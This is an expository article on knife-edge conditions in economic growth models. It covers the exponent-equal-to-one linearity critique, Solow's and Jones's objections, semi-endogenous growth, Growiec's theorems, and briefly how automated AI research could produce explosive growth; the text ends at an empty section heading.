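# Knife-edge conditions and explosive growth in endogenous growth models

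## What is a knife-edge condition in a growth model?

A knife-edge condition in a growth model is a requirement that a parameter take an exact value, so that almost any small change in it breaks the result. In the best-known case, which arises in many models, output can grow at a constant percentage rate for ever only if one exponent equals exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero. If it is slightly above 1, growth speeds up without limit and output becomes infinite in a finite time.

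Economists care about this condition because rich countries have grown at a roughly steady rate. In *Growth and Ideas*, a survey of growth theory, Jones (2004) puts income per person in the United States at about $1,800 in 1850 and $33,000 at the time of writing, or growth of a little under 2 percent a year. A theory of growth ought to reproduce that record. From the 1980s economists tried to do so with endogenous growth models, in which the growth rate results from decisions inside the model, such as how much to save, study or spend on research, instead of being set from outside. Critics replied that these models produced a constant rate only because their builders had set an exponent to 1. Economists who model artificial intelligence now ask whether automated research would raise the exponent above 1, in which case their models predict explosive growth.

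### The parts of a growth model

A production function is an equation that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. The most common one is the Cobb–Douglas form, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A is the stock of ideas or technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is the exponent on capital, 1 percent more capital yields about α percent more output. Jones uses one third as a benchmark for physical capital. At that value, doubling the machines while workers and ideas stay the same raises output by only 26 percent, and the next 26 percent requires twice as many new machines as the first. Economists call this diminishing returns.

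Diminishing returns apply when one input increases and the others stay fixed. By contrast, adding a second, identical factory with identical workers doubles output. Nobody has to invent the product again, because one factory's use of a design takes nothing away from another's. So doubling machines, workers and ideas together more than doubles output, and Jones traces most of the theory of idea-driven growth to this fact.

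An accumulable input is one that can be increased by investing output. A society can use part of its output to build more machines or computer chips, or to fund research that adds to the stock of ideas. It cannot turn output into more human workers in the same way, at least in today's rich economies. The distinction matters because a growing input has diminishing returns only when other inputs fail to grow with it. If machines could do every job in production, including building machines, scarce labour would no longer limit output. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the macroeconomics of advanced AI, find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically.

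Ideas have a production function of their own:

dA/dt = νE^λ A^φ

The left-hand side is the number of new ideas per year. E is research input, which in the simplest case means the number of researchers, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ describes how the output of new ideas changes with research input. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year, and λ falls below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how the existing stock of ideas, A, affects the search for new ones. Past discoveries may make researchers more productive, which raises φ. Or the easy discoveries may come first, leaving harder ones for later, which lowers φ and can make it negative. Many authors write β for 1 − φ, since the growth rate of A is then νE^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, a larger β makes this growth rate fall faster as A rises.

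On a balanced growth path, every variable grows at a constant rate. The rates may differ between variables, and some may be zero. Jones adds that the pattern must be able to continue forever. A balanced growth path formalizes "steady growth", and most growth models are designed to produce one.

### One equation with three outcomes

Much of the argument about knife-edges comes down to a single equation. Keep the number of researchers constant in the idea production function, and νE^λ becomes a fixed number, a. Or take the Cobb–Douglas function, hold labour and ideas constant, let people invest a fixed share of output and ignore wear and tear: the growth of capital then depends on capital alone, with α as the exponent. Either way the result has the form

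dX/dt = aX^φ

where X is whatever accumulates. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, aX^(φ−1), and the three outcomes are already visible in it. When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as X rises. When φ is above 1, it rises with X. Only at φ = 1 does X drop out and leave a constant rate, a.

The full solution takes three steps. First move everything containing X to one side:

X^(−φ) dX = a dt

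Then integrate from time 0, when X has the value X₀, to time t. For any φ other than 1 this gives

[X^(1−φ) − X₀^(1−φ)] / (1 − φ) = at

and solving for X yields

X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)at]^(1/(1−φ))

At φ = 1 the integral of 1/X is a logarithm, so the solution is the familiar exponential, X(t) = X₀e^(at).

If X starts at 1 and a = 0.02, growth begins at 2 percent a year whatever the exponent φ. The formula becomes X = (1 + 0.002t)^10 at φ = 0.9, X = e^(0.02t) at φ = 1, and X = (1 − 0.002t)^(−10) at φ = 1.1.

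| Year | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 50 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 100 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 9.31 |
| 250 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 400 | 357 | 2,981 | 9,765,625 |
| 500 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

By year 250, the growth rate has fallen to 1.3 percent on the first path and risen to 4 percent on the last. The first path takes 500 years to reach the level that the last reaches in 250.

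Even when its growth is "slow", X increases without limit. At φ = 0.9, it does so even though its growth rate tends to zero. At φ = 0.5, X grows like the square of time, and at φ = 0 it grows linearly. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, complains that economists sometimes infer a finite ceiling from a vanishing growth rate. That inference is wrong for this equation.

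When φ is above 1, X shows hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. At φ = 2, X takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 years the second time and 6.25 the third. Because the doubling time keeps halving, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. At φ = 1.1, the first doubling takes about 33 years and each later one takes 93 percent as long as its predecessor, so infinitely many doublings fit into 500 years.

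In the general solution the explosion occurs when the bracket hits zero, at

T = X₀^(1−φ) / [a(φ − 1)]

With the numbers used here, T = 50/(φ − 1). The blow-up occurs in year 50 if the exponent φ is 2, in year 100 if it is 1.5, and in year 5,000 if it is 1.01. Any φ above 1, however close to 1, produces a blow-up in finite time.

### What infinity means here

The date T is a finite-time singularity, meaning that the curve has a vertical asymptote there. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "singularity" in this mathematical sense, without the mystique the word has acquired in writing about AI. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some force that the equation leaves out must take over before T, much as a population of animals grows exponentially until food or space runs short. The equation can still be useful, because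 a hyperbola could describe a very large rise in X even if it fails well before T.

The most famous singularity of this sort was predicted for Friday, 13 November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population covering some two thousand years. On their curve, population is inversely proportional to the time remaining before the singularity, as in the equation above when φ = 2. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), published that day, reported that the precision was a joke. The date was von Foerster's birthday, and the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

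No such margin makes the forecast correct, though. Population growth had stopped following the curve decades earlier, as families in one country after another began to have fewer children. The equation had fit the previous two millennia, but it failed because it had no term for this change in behaviour. Jones, discussing a related model, notes that accelerating growth broadly fits human history but sharply contradicts the last century of demographic data.

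"Explosive growth" generally means any growth faster than exponential, with or without a singularity, but some authors use it for the weaker condition that world output grows at 30 percent a year. For dX/dt = aX^φ, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity, where X becomes infinite at a finite date. Under some other equations, X can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date.

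### An exact value against a range of values

Growiec calls a condition on a model's parameters a knife-edge condition if the set of parameter values that satisfy it has an empty interior. A point is in the interior of a set if one can move a little way from it in every direction without leaving the set. The condition φ = 1 has an empty interior because it holds at only one point on the line of possible exponents, so any change in φ, however small, violates it.

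A knife-edge condition can hold at more than one point. For example, a model might have one exponent for capital and one for ideas, and steady growth might require that they sum to 1. Infinitely many pairs meet this requirement, such as 0.3 and 0.7 or 0.5 and 0.5. But on a graph with one exponent on each axis, these pairs form a line, and a small change in almost any direction leaves it. The condition is still a knife-edge, but it is harder to see when it involves several parameters.

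By Growiec's definition, growth of exactly 2 percent requires a knife-edge condition, because a must be exactly 0.02. This condition is harmless, since growth at a = 0.021 is still steady, only a little faster. The condition φ = 1 is more troublesome because, as Growiec stresses, it marks a boundary between different kinds of behaviour. Growth fades if φ is below 1, and X explodes if φ is above 1, "no matter how tiny" the gap. Mathematicians call such a change a bifurcation. Growiec proves that knife-edges that mark such a boundary are much more widespread than the single equation would suggest.

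Explosive growth depends on a threshold condition, φ > 1, which a range of values satisfies. If the true exponent is 1.3, an estimate of 1.2 or 1.4 is still above the threshold. Fading growth also depends on a threshold condition, φ < 1, so steady growth is the only one of the three outcomes that requires an equality, φ = 1.

In current work on AI, results take the form of thresholds. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better technology speeds up research and higher output pays for more of it. Growth explodes in this model if those feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and any strength above that threshold is sufficient.

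The boundary also stays sharp when growth is random, at least in the one setting where researchers have worked it out exactly. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) replace the smooth growth of X with separate improvements that arrive at random moments, more often as X rises. They prove that an explosion is certain, though its date is random, when the exponent of the smooth equation exceeds 1, and impossible when the exponent is 1 or less.

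The objection that a model assumes an exact parameter value is serious for a theory of steady growth, but it doesn't apply to a theory of explosive growth, which only needs an exponent above 1. A forecast of explosive growth can be doubted for other reasons, because the exponent may not be above 1 or a power of X may be the wrong functional form. The forecast is also robust in a limited sense, since raising φ from 1.1 to 1.5 still produces an explosion but makes it happen 400 years earlier.

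A knife-edge condition can still be true. It is defined by the shape of the set of parameter values that satisfy it, not by how probable those values are. There may be a reason for a parameter to equal exactly 1, even if a number that could have taken any value would seem unlikely to. For example, the interest on a savings account is exactly proportional to the balance because the contract is written that way, and the balance therefore grows exponentially. A growth theorist who sets φ = 1 needs to give a reason of that kind.

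The phrase also has an older meaning in economics. In the growth model that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar developed in the 1930s and 1940s, the knife-edge was a growth path. An economy that strayed slightly from this path would drift further away, into rising unemployment or rising prices, even with the model's parameters unchanged. The newer sense concerns how a model's forecast changes when a parameter changes.

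### How long the paths look alike

The first rows of the table show how hard it is to tell the three paths apart early on. After 50 years they stand at 2.59, 2.72 and 2.87, with growth rates of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 percent. Wars, recessions and changes in how statisticians measure output could easily hide differences of that size. The paths are even harder to tell apart when the exponent is closer to 1. With exponents of 0.99 and 1.01, X stands at 7.24 and 7.54 after a century, against 7.39 for exact exponential growth, although growth will eventually fade on the first path and explode on the second. Growiec concludes that no real-world data could ever statistically reject a sufficiently small deviation from φ = 1. A long record of steady growth is therefore good evidence that the exponent has been near 1, but cannot be evidence that it equals 1.

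Temple (2003), in *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories*, argues that economists put too much weight on what their models imply for the very long run, and so pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. In a thirty-year forecast with a starting growth rate of 2 percent, it makes little difference to assume φ = 1 when the true value is 0.98 or 1.02. The error grows as the horizon lengthens, as φ moves away from 1, or as the starting rate rises. If X starts by growing at 50 percent a year instead of 2, everything in the table happens 25 times sooner, and the blow-up at φ = 1.1 comes in year 20. Growiec grants that the infinite long run may be the wrong horizon, but points out that the theory does not determine whether the divergence will become visible in 5 years or in 555.

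Forecasts of the blow-up date are also sensitive to values of φ near the boundary. Suppose an economist is sure that φ exceeds 1 but considers every value between 1 and 2 equally likely. With the numbers used above, φ = 1.5 gives a blow-up in year 100, so the chance of a blow-up within a century is one half. The average date, however, is infinite, because values just above 1 delay the blow-up so much that they dominate the average. Li and colleagues prove the same for their random version of the model. If the exponent may lie arbitrarily close to its critical value, the expected wait is infinite even though the explosion is certain.

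## Why was early endogenous growth theory accused of assuming its result?

Until the 1980s, most economists explained growth with Robert Solow's 1956 model. Capital in that model has diminishing returns, so a country that starts to save more becomes richer but grows faster only for a while. Lasting growth comes from technology, and economists using the model assume the rate at which technology improves. Endogenous growth theorists explained that rate by people's decisions, but each of their founding models contained a growth equation of the form dX/dt = aX^φ with φ set to 1, which makes the equation exactly linear. X stands for something different in each model, and the exponent is easy to overlook because an exponent of 1 is normally left out.

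### Where the linear equation sits

The simplest example is the AK model, named after its production function, Y = AK, where A is a fixed number rather than a growing stock of ideas. If people invest a share i of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate iA − δ. With A = 0.3 and δ = 5 percent, a country that always invests 20 percent of its output grows forever at 1 percent a year, and one that always invests 25 percent grows forever at 2.5 percent.

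Machines alone have diminishing returns, so AK theorists widened the meaning of capital. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) sets out a version in which output depends on physical capital, with an exponent of α, and human capital, meaning people's skills, with an exponent of 1 − α. People can accumulate both, and the exponents sum to exactly 1. Other AK models keep diminishing returns inside each firm but add a benefit that spills over from other firms' capital. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) points out that if a firm's own capital has an exponent of one third, the spillover needs an exponent of exactly two thirds.

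Lucas (1988), in *On the mechanics of economic development*, made human capital the engine of growth. His first equation for a person's skill, h, was a general one:

dh/dt = h^φ G(1 − u)

Here 1 − u is the share of working time that people spend learning, and G is a function that increases with that share. Lucas noted that with an exponent below 1, the growth rate of skill would tend to zero however much people studied. He instead chose the linear form that the economist Hirofumi Uzawa had used in 1965 because, he wrote, it "exhibits sustained per-capita income growth from endogenous human capital accumulation alone". Horii cites this passage as a clear example of a theorist justifying an exact exponent by the outcome it produces.

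Lucas offered some independent support for the linear form. People learn quickly when young and slowly later, which could reflect either diminishing returns or a finite life, since the reward for learning shrinks as fewer working years remain. Sherwin Rosen had shown in 1976 that the linear form was consistent with the evidence on individual earnings. But earnings over one lifetime are a weak test of whether growth can continue forever. To extend the equation from a person to a family that continues through its descendants, Lucas also had to assume that each new member starts with skills proportional to those the older members have already reached, which requires a second exponent of 1.

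In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the accumulating quantity, A, is the number of designs for new products. Romer set both exponents in the idea production function to 1, so dA/dt = νEA and designs grow at the rate νE. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a century ago but can draw on a hundred more years of designs, and Romer assumed that research productivity rises in exact proportion to the stock of designs.

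Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth depends on linearity in A, and that such growth was therefore closer to an assumption of the model than to a result. With an exponent below 1, skilled people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He kept the linear form partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research was running out of opportunities. He also thought that the equation's behaviour at enormous values of A, far in the future, had little bearing on the question he cared about, which was what makes growth faster or slower. Temple later defended knife-edge models with much the same argument.

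Aghion and Howitt (1990), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, put the linearity in product quality. In their model, firms compete to invent better versions of existing goods, and each winner drives the previous one out of the market. Each innovation multiplies quality by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.1, one innovation raises quality from 1 to 1.1 and a much later one raises it from 100 to 110, a step a hundred times larger that takes no more research. Groth (2010), in *A review of innovation-based growth models*, averages a simplified version of the model over many products and arrives at Romer's equation, with quality in place of designs. The fixed factor sets the exponent on quality in that equation to 1, although the verbal description of the model doesn't mention an exponent.

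### Solow's objection

Lucas had warned that slightly diminishing returns would end growth in his model. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Solow added that slightly increasing returns would be just as destructive, and that he had not seen anyone acknowledge this in print.

Suppose that output is K^(1+h), where h is a small positive number, and that people invest a fraction s of it. Then

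dK/dt = sK^(1+h)

which is the equation of the previous section with φ = 1 + h and a = s. Its blow-up date is K₀^(−h)/(sh). Because initial output Y₀ is K₀^(1+h), the term K₀^(−h) equals K₀/Y₀, the ratio of capital to output at the start. So

T = (K₀/Y₀) / (sh)

Solow gave the example of h = 0.05, where 20 percent more capital yields a little over 21 percent more output. Statisticians might never detect so small a departure from constant returns to capital, but with a saving rate of 0.1 and an initial capital–output ratio of 1, it makes output infinite in 200 years.

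The 200-year figure assumes fast initial growth. A capital–output ratio of 1 and an investment rate of 10 percent imply that capital is already growing at 10 percent a year. If the ratio is 3, growth starts at 3.3 percent and the blow-up moves to year 600. Solow said that nobody should take such a calculation literally, and his point holds with either ratio. With his original figures, a defender of constant returns could put the explosion a million years away only by assuming an exponent of 1.00001, which no one could tell apart from 1. Solow wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns.

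Constant returns to ordinary inputs have a justification, since duplicating a factory doubles output. Groth explains that this argument does not support Romer's assumption about φ, which measures how a larger stock of ideas affects each researcher's productivity. Copying a laboratory and its staff increases research input, but we can't infer that effect from it.

Solow made a related complaint about innovation. More research permanently speeds up growth if each innovation raises productivity by a given percentage, but it brings only a one-time gain in productivity if each innovation adds a given amount. Solow did not know which assumption was closer to the truth, but he objected to theorists choosing the first without evidence, because that was only "to assume the more powerful conclusion". They would then "pull out the very plum they have inserted" and think they had proved something. He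 still thought that modelling how research produces technology was the most valuable part of the new theory, and he urged theorists to look for better equations in case studies and business histories.

### More researchers, but no faster growth

Jones brought data to the dispute. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards. From this Jones derived a test. If a model correctly predicts that a lasting rise in some quantity causes a lasting rise in growth, then either that quantity has shown no large lasting rise or something else has cancelled its effect.

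AK models fail this test on investment. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, spending on machinery and other equipment rose from a little over 4 percent of output to more than 7 percent in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and from about 3.5 to more than 9 percent in Japan. If anything, growth rates fell. Jones estimated that a permanent rise of one percentage point in the investment rate eventually raises output per person by about 1 percent, with nearly all of the gain arriving within six years. Growth then returns to its old rate, as Solow's 1956 model predicts.

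The research-based models fail by a wider margin. In Romer's equation the growth rate is νE, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. Economists call this the scale effect, because it also implies that a larger economy, with the same share of its people in research, grows faster. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, which should have raised a growth rate of 2 percent to about 10 percent. Instead, growth in US total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for, showed no clear trend. Japan's research workforce more than tripled between 1965 and 1987 while its productivity growth declined.

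These figures are uncertain. Growth rates vary a lot from year to year, and Jones's 95 percent confidence interval allows for a rise of up to 1.88 percentage points in average US growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987. That would double the growth rate, well short of what the scale effect predicts. Ideas also cross borders, so American productivity may depend on research done elsewhere. But research employment had been rising in France and Germany too, and pooling the four countries doesn't remove the contradiction. Groth reports that later studies mostly supported Jones, but lists three that partly challenged the finding.

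Jones considered it ad hoc to defend the equation by supposing that ν had been falling at just the rate needed to offset the extra researchers. He preferred to give up φ = 1, which he called "a completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns" in the second of his 1995 papers (quoted in Horii).

### Growth with φ below 1

That second paper, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, keeps most of Romer's model, including the firms that do research for profit, and changes the equation for ideas. The derivation of its long-run growth rate is short. As before, ideas grow at the rate

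g = νE^λ / A^(1−φ)

On a balanced growth path g is constant, so the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn / (1 − φ)

In Jones's model income per person grows at this rate too.

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, λ = 0.5 because researchers often duplicate one another's work, and φ = 0. Then g = 0.5 × 4 / 1 = 2 percent. If ideas are growing at 3 percent, the bottom of the fraction rises faster than the top, and growth slows towards 2 percent. If they are growing at 1 percent, growth rises towards 2 percent. A small error in φ now has little effect on the long-run rate, which is 2.2 percent at φ = 0.1 and 1.8 percent at φ = −0.1. The formula requires only the threshold condition φ < 1.

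The example is close to the American record. The research workforce grew fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, or a little over 4 percent a year, while income per person grew at about 1.9 percent a year. Jones's equation predicts constant growth alongside a rising number of researchers, a combination that contradicts Romer's equation.

It also predicts slower long-run growth. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because researchers would eventually make up the whole population. In a later restatement, Jones argues that because people produce ideas and one person's idea can raise everyone's income, income growth ultimately depends on population growth. With the same λ and φ and a population growing at 1 percent, long-run growth would be 0.5 percent a year instead of 2. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) accordingly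 argued that rising education and research effort had kept the United States far from its long-run path.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. People still produce technology by deliberate research, but growth lasts only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and government policy no longer sets the long-run rate. Suppose a subsidy doubles the number of researchers in the example, which then resumes growing by 4 percent a year. Growth jumps from 2 to 2.8 percent and then sinks back to 2. The stock of ideas ends up permanently 41 percent above its old path, since 2^(λ/(1−φ)) is 1.41. The exponent λ/(1 − φ), or λ/β, is called the returns to research, r. It is the percentage gain in technology from a lasting 1 percent rise in research input, and it equals 0.5 in this example.

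The formula gives higher growth rates as φ approaches 1, with 4 percent at φ = 0.5 and 20 percent at φ = 0.9, but it no longer applies at φ = 1. The growth rate is then νE^λ, which itself grows at the rate λn. In the example it would double about every 35 years, from 2 percent to 4 and then to 8. Jones calls this explosive, and it is faster than any exponential, although A remains finite at every date. Romer had avoided the problem by holding the population constant. Steady growth in his model therefore depended on two exact values, an exponent of 1 and zero growth in the number of researchers.

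### Several kinds of technology

In the late 1990s, Alwyn Young, Peter Howitt and others tried to remove the scale effect while still letting policy influence long-run growth. They combined Romer's growing variety of products with Aghion and Howitt's rising product quality. In these models, the number of products grows with the population, and the extra researchers spread out over them. The number of researchers per product stays constant, which keeps the growth rate of quality constant. A subsidy that puts more researchers on each product raises growth permanently.

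Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, asked what happens if discoveries of one kind also affect research of the other kind. Write V for the number of product varieties and Q for their quality. For both to grow at constant rates, the same step as in Jones's derivation now gives two equations, one for each kind of research:

n = a₁g_V + b₁g_Q

n = a₂g_V + b₂g_Q

Like β, the coefficients measure how quickly further percentage gains become harder as the number of varieties grows (a) and as quality rises (b).

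Two equations in two unknowns normally have one solution. If n is 1.5 percent, a₁ and b₂ are 1, and b₁ and a₂ are 0.5, then variety and quality both grow at 1 percent a year. A subsidy cannot change these long-run rates, so growth is semi-endogenous again. Policy can influence the long-run rate only if the second equation repeats the first, which takes two coincidences, a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂. In the models of the late 1990s, both a's were 1 and both b's were 0. Each equation then sets the growth rate of variety equal to n and does not restrict the growth of quality. If b₂ is 0.1 instead of 0, both equations can hold only when g_Q is zero, so quality growth fades away.

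Li then extended the argument to k kinds of technology, because real products improve in many ways, as computers do in speed, memory and screens. The model then has k equations with k coefficients each. One equation repeats another only if all k coefficients match, so Li concluded that fully endogenous growth needs at least k knife-edge conditions. Making the model more realistic in this way would therefore make such growth less likely.

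The count is right for two kinds of technology but too high for three or more, because an equation can then also be redundant by being a weighted average of the others. All k coefficients must still match that average, but k − 2 of the weights are free, so only two independent conditions remain, however large k is. Fully endogenous growth in this family of models therefore depends on at least two coincidences that semi-endogenous growth does not need.

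Li thought it premature to conclude that growth is semi-endogenous in general. That conclusion depends on treating the spillovers between kinds of research as fixed, but firms pay for training and laboratories partly to absorb what others have discovered. If the spillovers respond to incentives, some economic force might push them towards the values that fully endogenous growth requires. Li knew of no such mechanism but did not rule one out.

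## Does every model of steady exponential growth need a knife-edge?

Semi-endogenous growth theory also needs a knife-edge condition, although Jones's equation for ideas works at any φ below 1. The theory's long-run growth rate, λn/(1 − φ), is constant only if n is, and in the long run n is the growth rate of the population. A constant n requires another linear equation, dL/dt = nL. Jones later acknowledged that "any model of sustained exponential growth requires such a knife-edge condition", including his own. Economists who use Solow's 1956 model also obtain lasting growth by adding a linear equation, dA/dt = gA for technology, and they give no reason for its form.

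### Linearity in the population equation

The assumption becomes visible if population has an exponent of its own, η. When everyone does research, the model is

dA/dt = νL^λ A^φ

dL/dt = nL^η

and dividing each equation by its own variable gives the growth rates

g_A = νL^λ A^(φ−1)

g_L = nL^(η−1)

On a balanced growth path neither rate changes. A 1 percent rise in A changes g_A by φ − 1 percent, and a 1 percent rise in L changes it by λ percent. Only L affects g_L. The two rates therefore stay constant only if

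(φ − 1)g_A + λg_L = 0

(η − 1)g_L = 0

The determinant of this pair of equations is (φ − 1)(η − 1). If it is not zero, the only solution is g_A = g_L = 0, which means no growth. Steady growth therefore requires φ = 1 or η = 1.

Jones's theory has η = 1, so the first equation gives his formula for the growth of ideas. Romer's theory has φ = 1, which reduces the first equation to λg_L = 0, so the population must also stay constant.

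Jones's theory has the same three outcomes as the models it replaced, depending on whether η is below, equal to, or above 1. Suppose the population starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 percent a year. At η = 0.9, population growth falls to 0.67 percent after 500 years and 0.5 percent after 1,000, and the growth of ideas eventually fades with it. At η = 1.1, population growth reaches 2 percent after 500 years, and the population becomes infinite in year 1,000.

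In larger models the exact value need not belong to any single exponent. Take an economy with a constant population in which research uses machines:

dK/dt = sK^α A^(1−α)

dA/dt = bK^γ A^φ

The growth rate of capital is s(A/K)^(1−α), so it stays constant only if K and A grow at the same rate. In that case, the growth rate of ideas, bK^γ A^(φ−1), stays constant only if γ + φ = 1. With γ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6, growth can be steady even though no exponent equals 1. If γ stays at 0.4, growth fades at φ = 0.59 and explodes at φ = 0.61. According to Growiec, the linearity critique was extended to restrictions that involve several equations, like this one, by Li and then by Thomas Christiaans in *Types of Balanced Growth* (2004).

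The equation also doesn't have to be linear from the start. If dK/dt = sK^α + bK, with α below 1, the first term shrinks relative to the second as capital accumulates, and the growth rate approaches b. The exponent on K in the second term must still be exactly 1.

### A theorem about all balanced growth paths

Growiec proved in 2007 that the reasoning in the two-variable example applies to balanced growth in general. Take a model with k variables, in which each growth rate is a smooth function of the levels of all k. A k-by-k table can record how much each growth rate changes when each variable rises by 1 percent. Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian matrix, J. Over time, each growth rate changes by the sum of its responses to the k variables, each multiplied by the growth rate of that variable. On a balanced growth path all these sums are zero:

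Jg = 0

where g is the list of growth rates. If at least one variable is growing, g is not a list of zeros, and the equation can hold only if J is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero. In the example with population, the determinant of J is (φ − 1)(η − 1) multiplied by the two growth rates.

A zero determinant is a knife-edge condition. Adding a small number ε to every entry on the diagonal of J turns the determinant into a polynomial in ε, which equals zero for at most k values of ε. So almost any such change, however small, makes steady growth impossible.

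The result extends to higher-order models, which specify how fast a rate of change itself changes, because treating that rate as an additional variable turns them into first-order models. The result also extends to discrete-time models, which move in steps of, say, a year. In these models, the ratio of a variable to its value in the previous step replaces the growth rate.

Balanced growth usually needs a second exact assumption, which Uzawa identified in 1961. Unless the production function is Cobb–Douglas, better technology must act exactly as if it multiplied the number of workers. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones describes a possible reason for this, which he worked out in 2005. If the productivity of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas become rarer according to a power law, then in the long run the production function is Cobb–Douglas and technology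 multiplies labour. This replaces an exact assumption about production with one about how the productivity of ideas is distributed.

### Patterns other than the exponential

Even if exponential growth always needs an exact parameter value, a looser idea of regular behaviour might not. *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Groth, Koch and Steger, 2006) proposed "regular growth", in which the growth rate declines at a speed proportional to the growth rate itself. The paper illustrates this with Jones's model with a constant population, where the equation for ideas is dA/dt = aA^φ. Every φ below 1 produces regular growth, with β = 1 − φ as the constant of proportionality, so only a threshold condition seems necessary.

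Growiec replied in 2010 that an exact assumption remains, in the form of the equation. Let φ = 0.5 and a = 0.02, and let A start at 1. Ideas pass 400 in year 1,900 and keep growing. But if society also forgets 0.1 percent of its ideas each year, the equation becomes

dA/dt = 0.02A^0.5 − 0.001A

and A never gets past 400. With +0.001A instead, growth never drops below 0.1 percent a year and becomes exponential in the limit. Regular growth can last forever only if the coefficient on that extra term is exactly zero.

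Growiec's general claim covers any pattern that a modeller fixes in advance and can write as a sufficiently smooth equation. Many of these patterns are exponential growth in another variable. In logistic growth, the S-shaped curve that biologists use for a population with limited food, the ratio of the room already filled to the room left grows exponentially. In double exponential growth, the logarithm of X grows exponentially, so X eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. Solow had overlooked this possibility when he wrote that a rising growth rate makes capital infinite in finite time. Each of these patterns therefore needs the same exact condition as exponential growth in the other variable. A more general pattern still needs an exact condition, but at another level. Exponential growth requires a constant growth rate, while regular growth lets the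 growth rate change but requires a constant β.

A growth pattern that needs a knife-edge condition to hold exactly can still hold approximately without it. In 1988 Ronald Lee modelled the long acceleration of growth in human history, in which a larger population found more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. Jones shows that Lee's model produces double exponential growth only if φ = 1 and the growth of ideas is proportional to the logarithm of population. When Jones set φ below 1 and solved a more realistic version by computer, growth was no longer exactly double exponential, but it still accelerated for thousands of years.

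The proof of Growiec's general theorem also shows less than the theorem claims. He adds a small constant ε to one of a model's equations and notes that the old path no longer satisfies it. But if the equation is (dX/dt)/X − 0.02 = 0, adding ε only lowers the growth rate slightly below 2 percent, and growth is still exponential. To end exponential growth, the added term would have to make the growth rate vary over time, for example by depending on X.

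Growiec's theorem on bifurcations, in the same paper, uses a term that does bend it. He takes any model in which some variable grows without limit but does not explode, and adds a small multiple of a higher power. For example, let X start at 1 and follow

dX/dt = 0.02X + cX²

At c = 0.00001, the second term starts at 1/2,000 the size of the first, but X becomes infinite in year 380. At c = −0.00001, X levels off at 2,000. In discrete time, X can still level off, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date because it moves in steps.

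The added term starts out tiny, but it is as large as the original one by the time X reaches 2,000. The theorem therefore shows that long-run forecasts depend on forces too weak to notice today, but it does not show that such forces exist. Forecasts of explosive growth are just as vulnerable. Subtracting 0.00001X² from dX/dt = 0.02X^1.1 makes X level off at about 4,650 instead of exploding.

### Whether a knife-edge is a reason to reject a model

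If every model of steady growth has a knife-edge, economists can't use knife-edges to tell good models from bad ones. Temple had already argued in 2003 that economists should not dismiss a model for having one. In a passage that Growiec quotes, he describes restrictive assumptions as a way to run experiments while "holding certain variables constant". An economist who wants to know how a tax affects saving over twenty years may set φ = 1 only to keep technology growing steadily. Temple also warns that worrying about knife-edges can push researchers towards models that are "not wholly sensible".

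This defence works when the answer hardly depends on whether φ is exactly 1. Romer concludes that a research subsidy raises growth permanently, whereas in Jones's model it does so only temporarily. Near a long-run growth rate of 2 percent, the extra growth in Jones's model halves about every 690 years if φ is 0.95, so calling it permanent does little harm. If φ is 0, the extra growth halves every 35 years, and calling it permanent misleads anyone planning for the next century. Jones's evidence that growth did not rise with the number of researchers suggests that φ is well below 1, so Temple's rule does little to defend Romer's conclusion.

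Growiec leaves open how much economists should worry about his theorems. They might confine themselves to finite periods, as Temple recommends, or accept knife-edges as unavoidable and compare models on other grounds. The most radical response he considers is to stop designing models to reproduce a smooth aggregate curve, and instead measure how people and firms behave and add up the results. Such a model could produce nearly steady growth without anyone choosing an exponent to ensure it.

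### Reasons for an exact value

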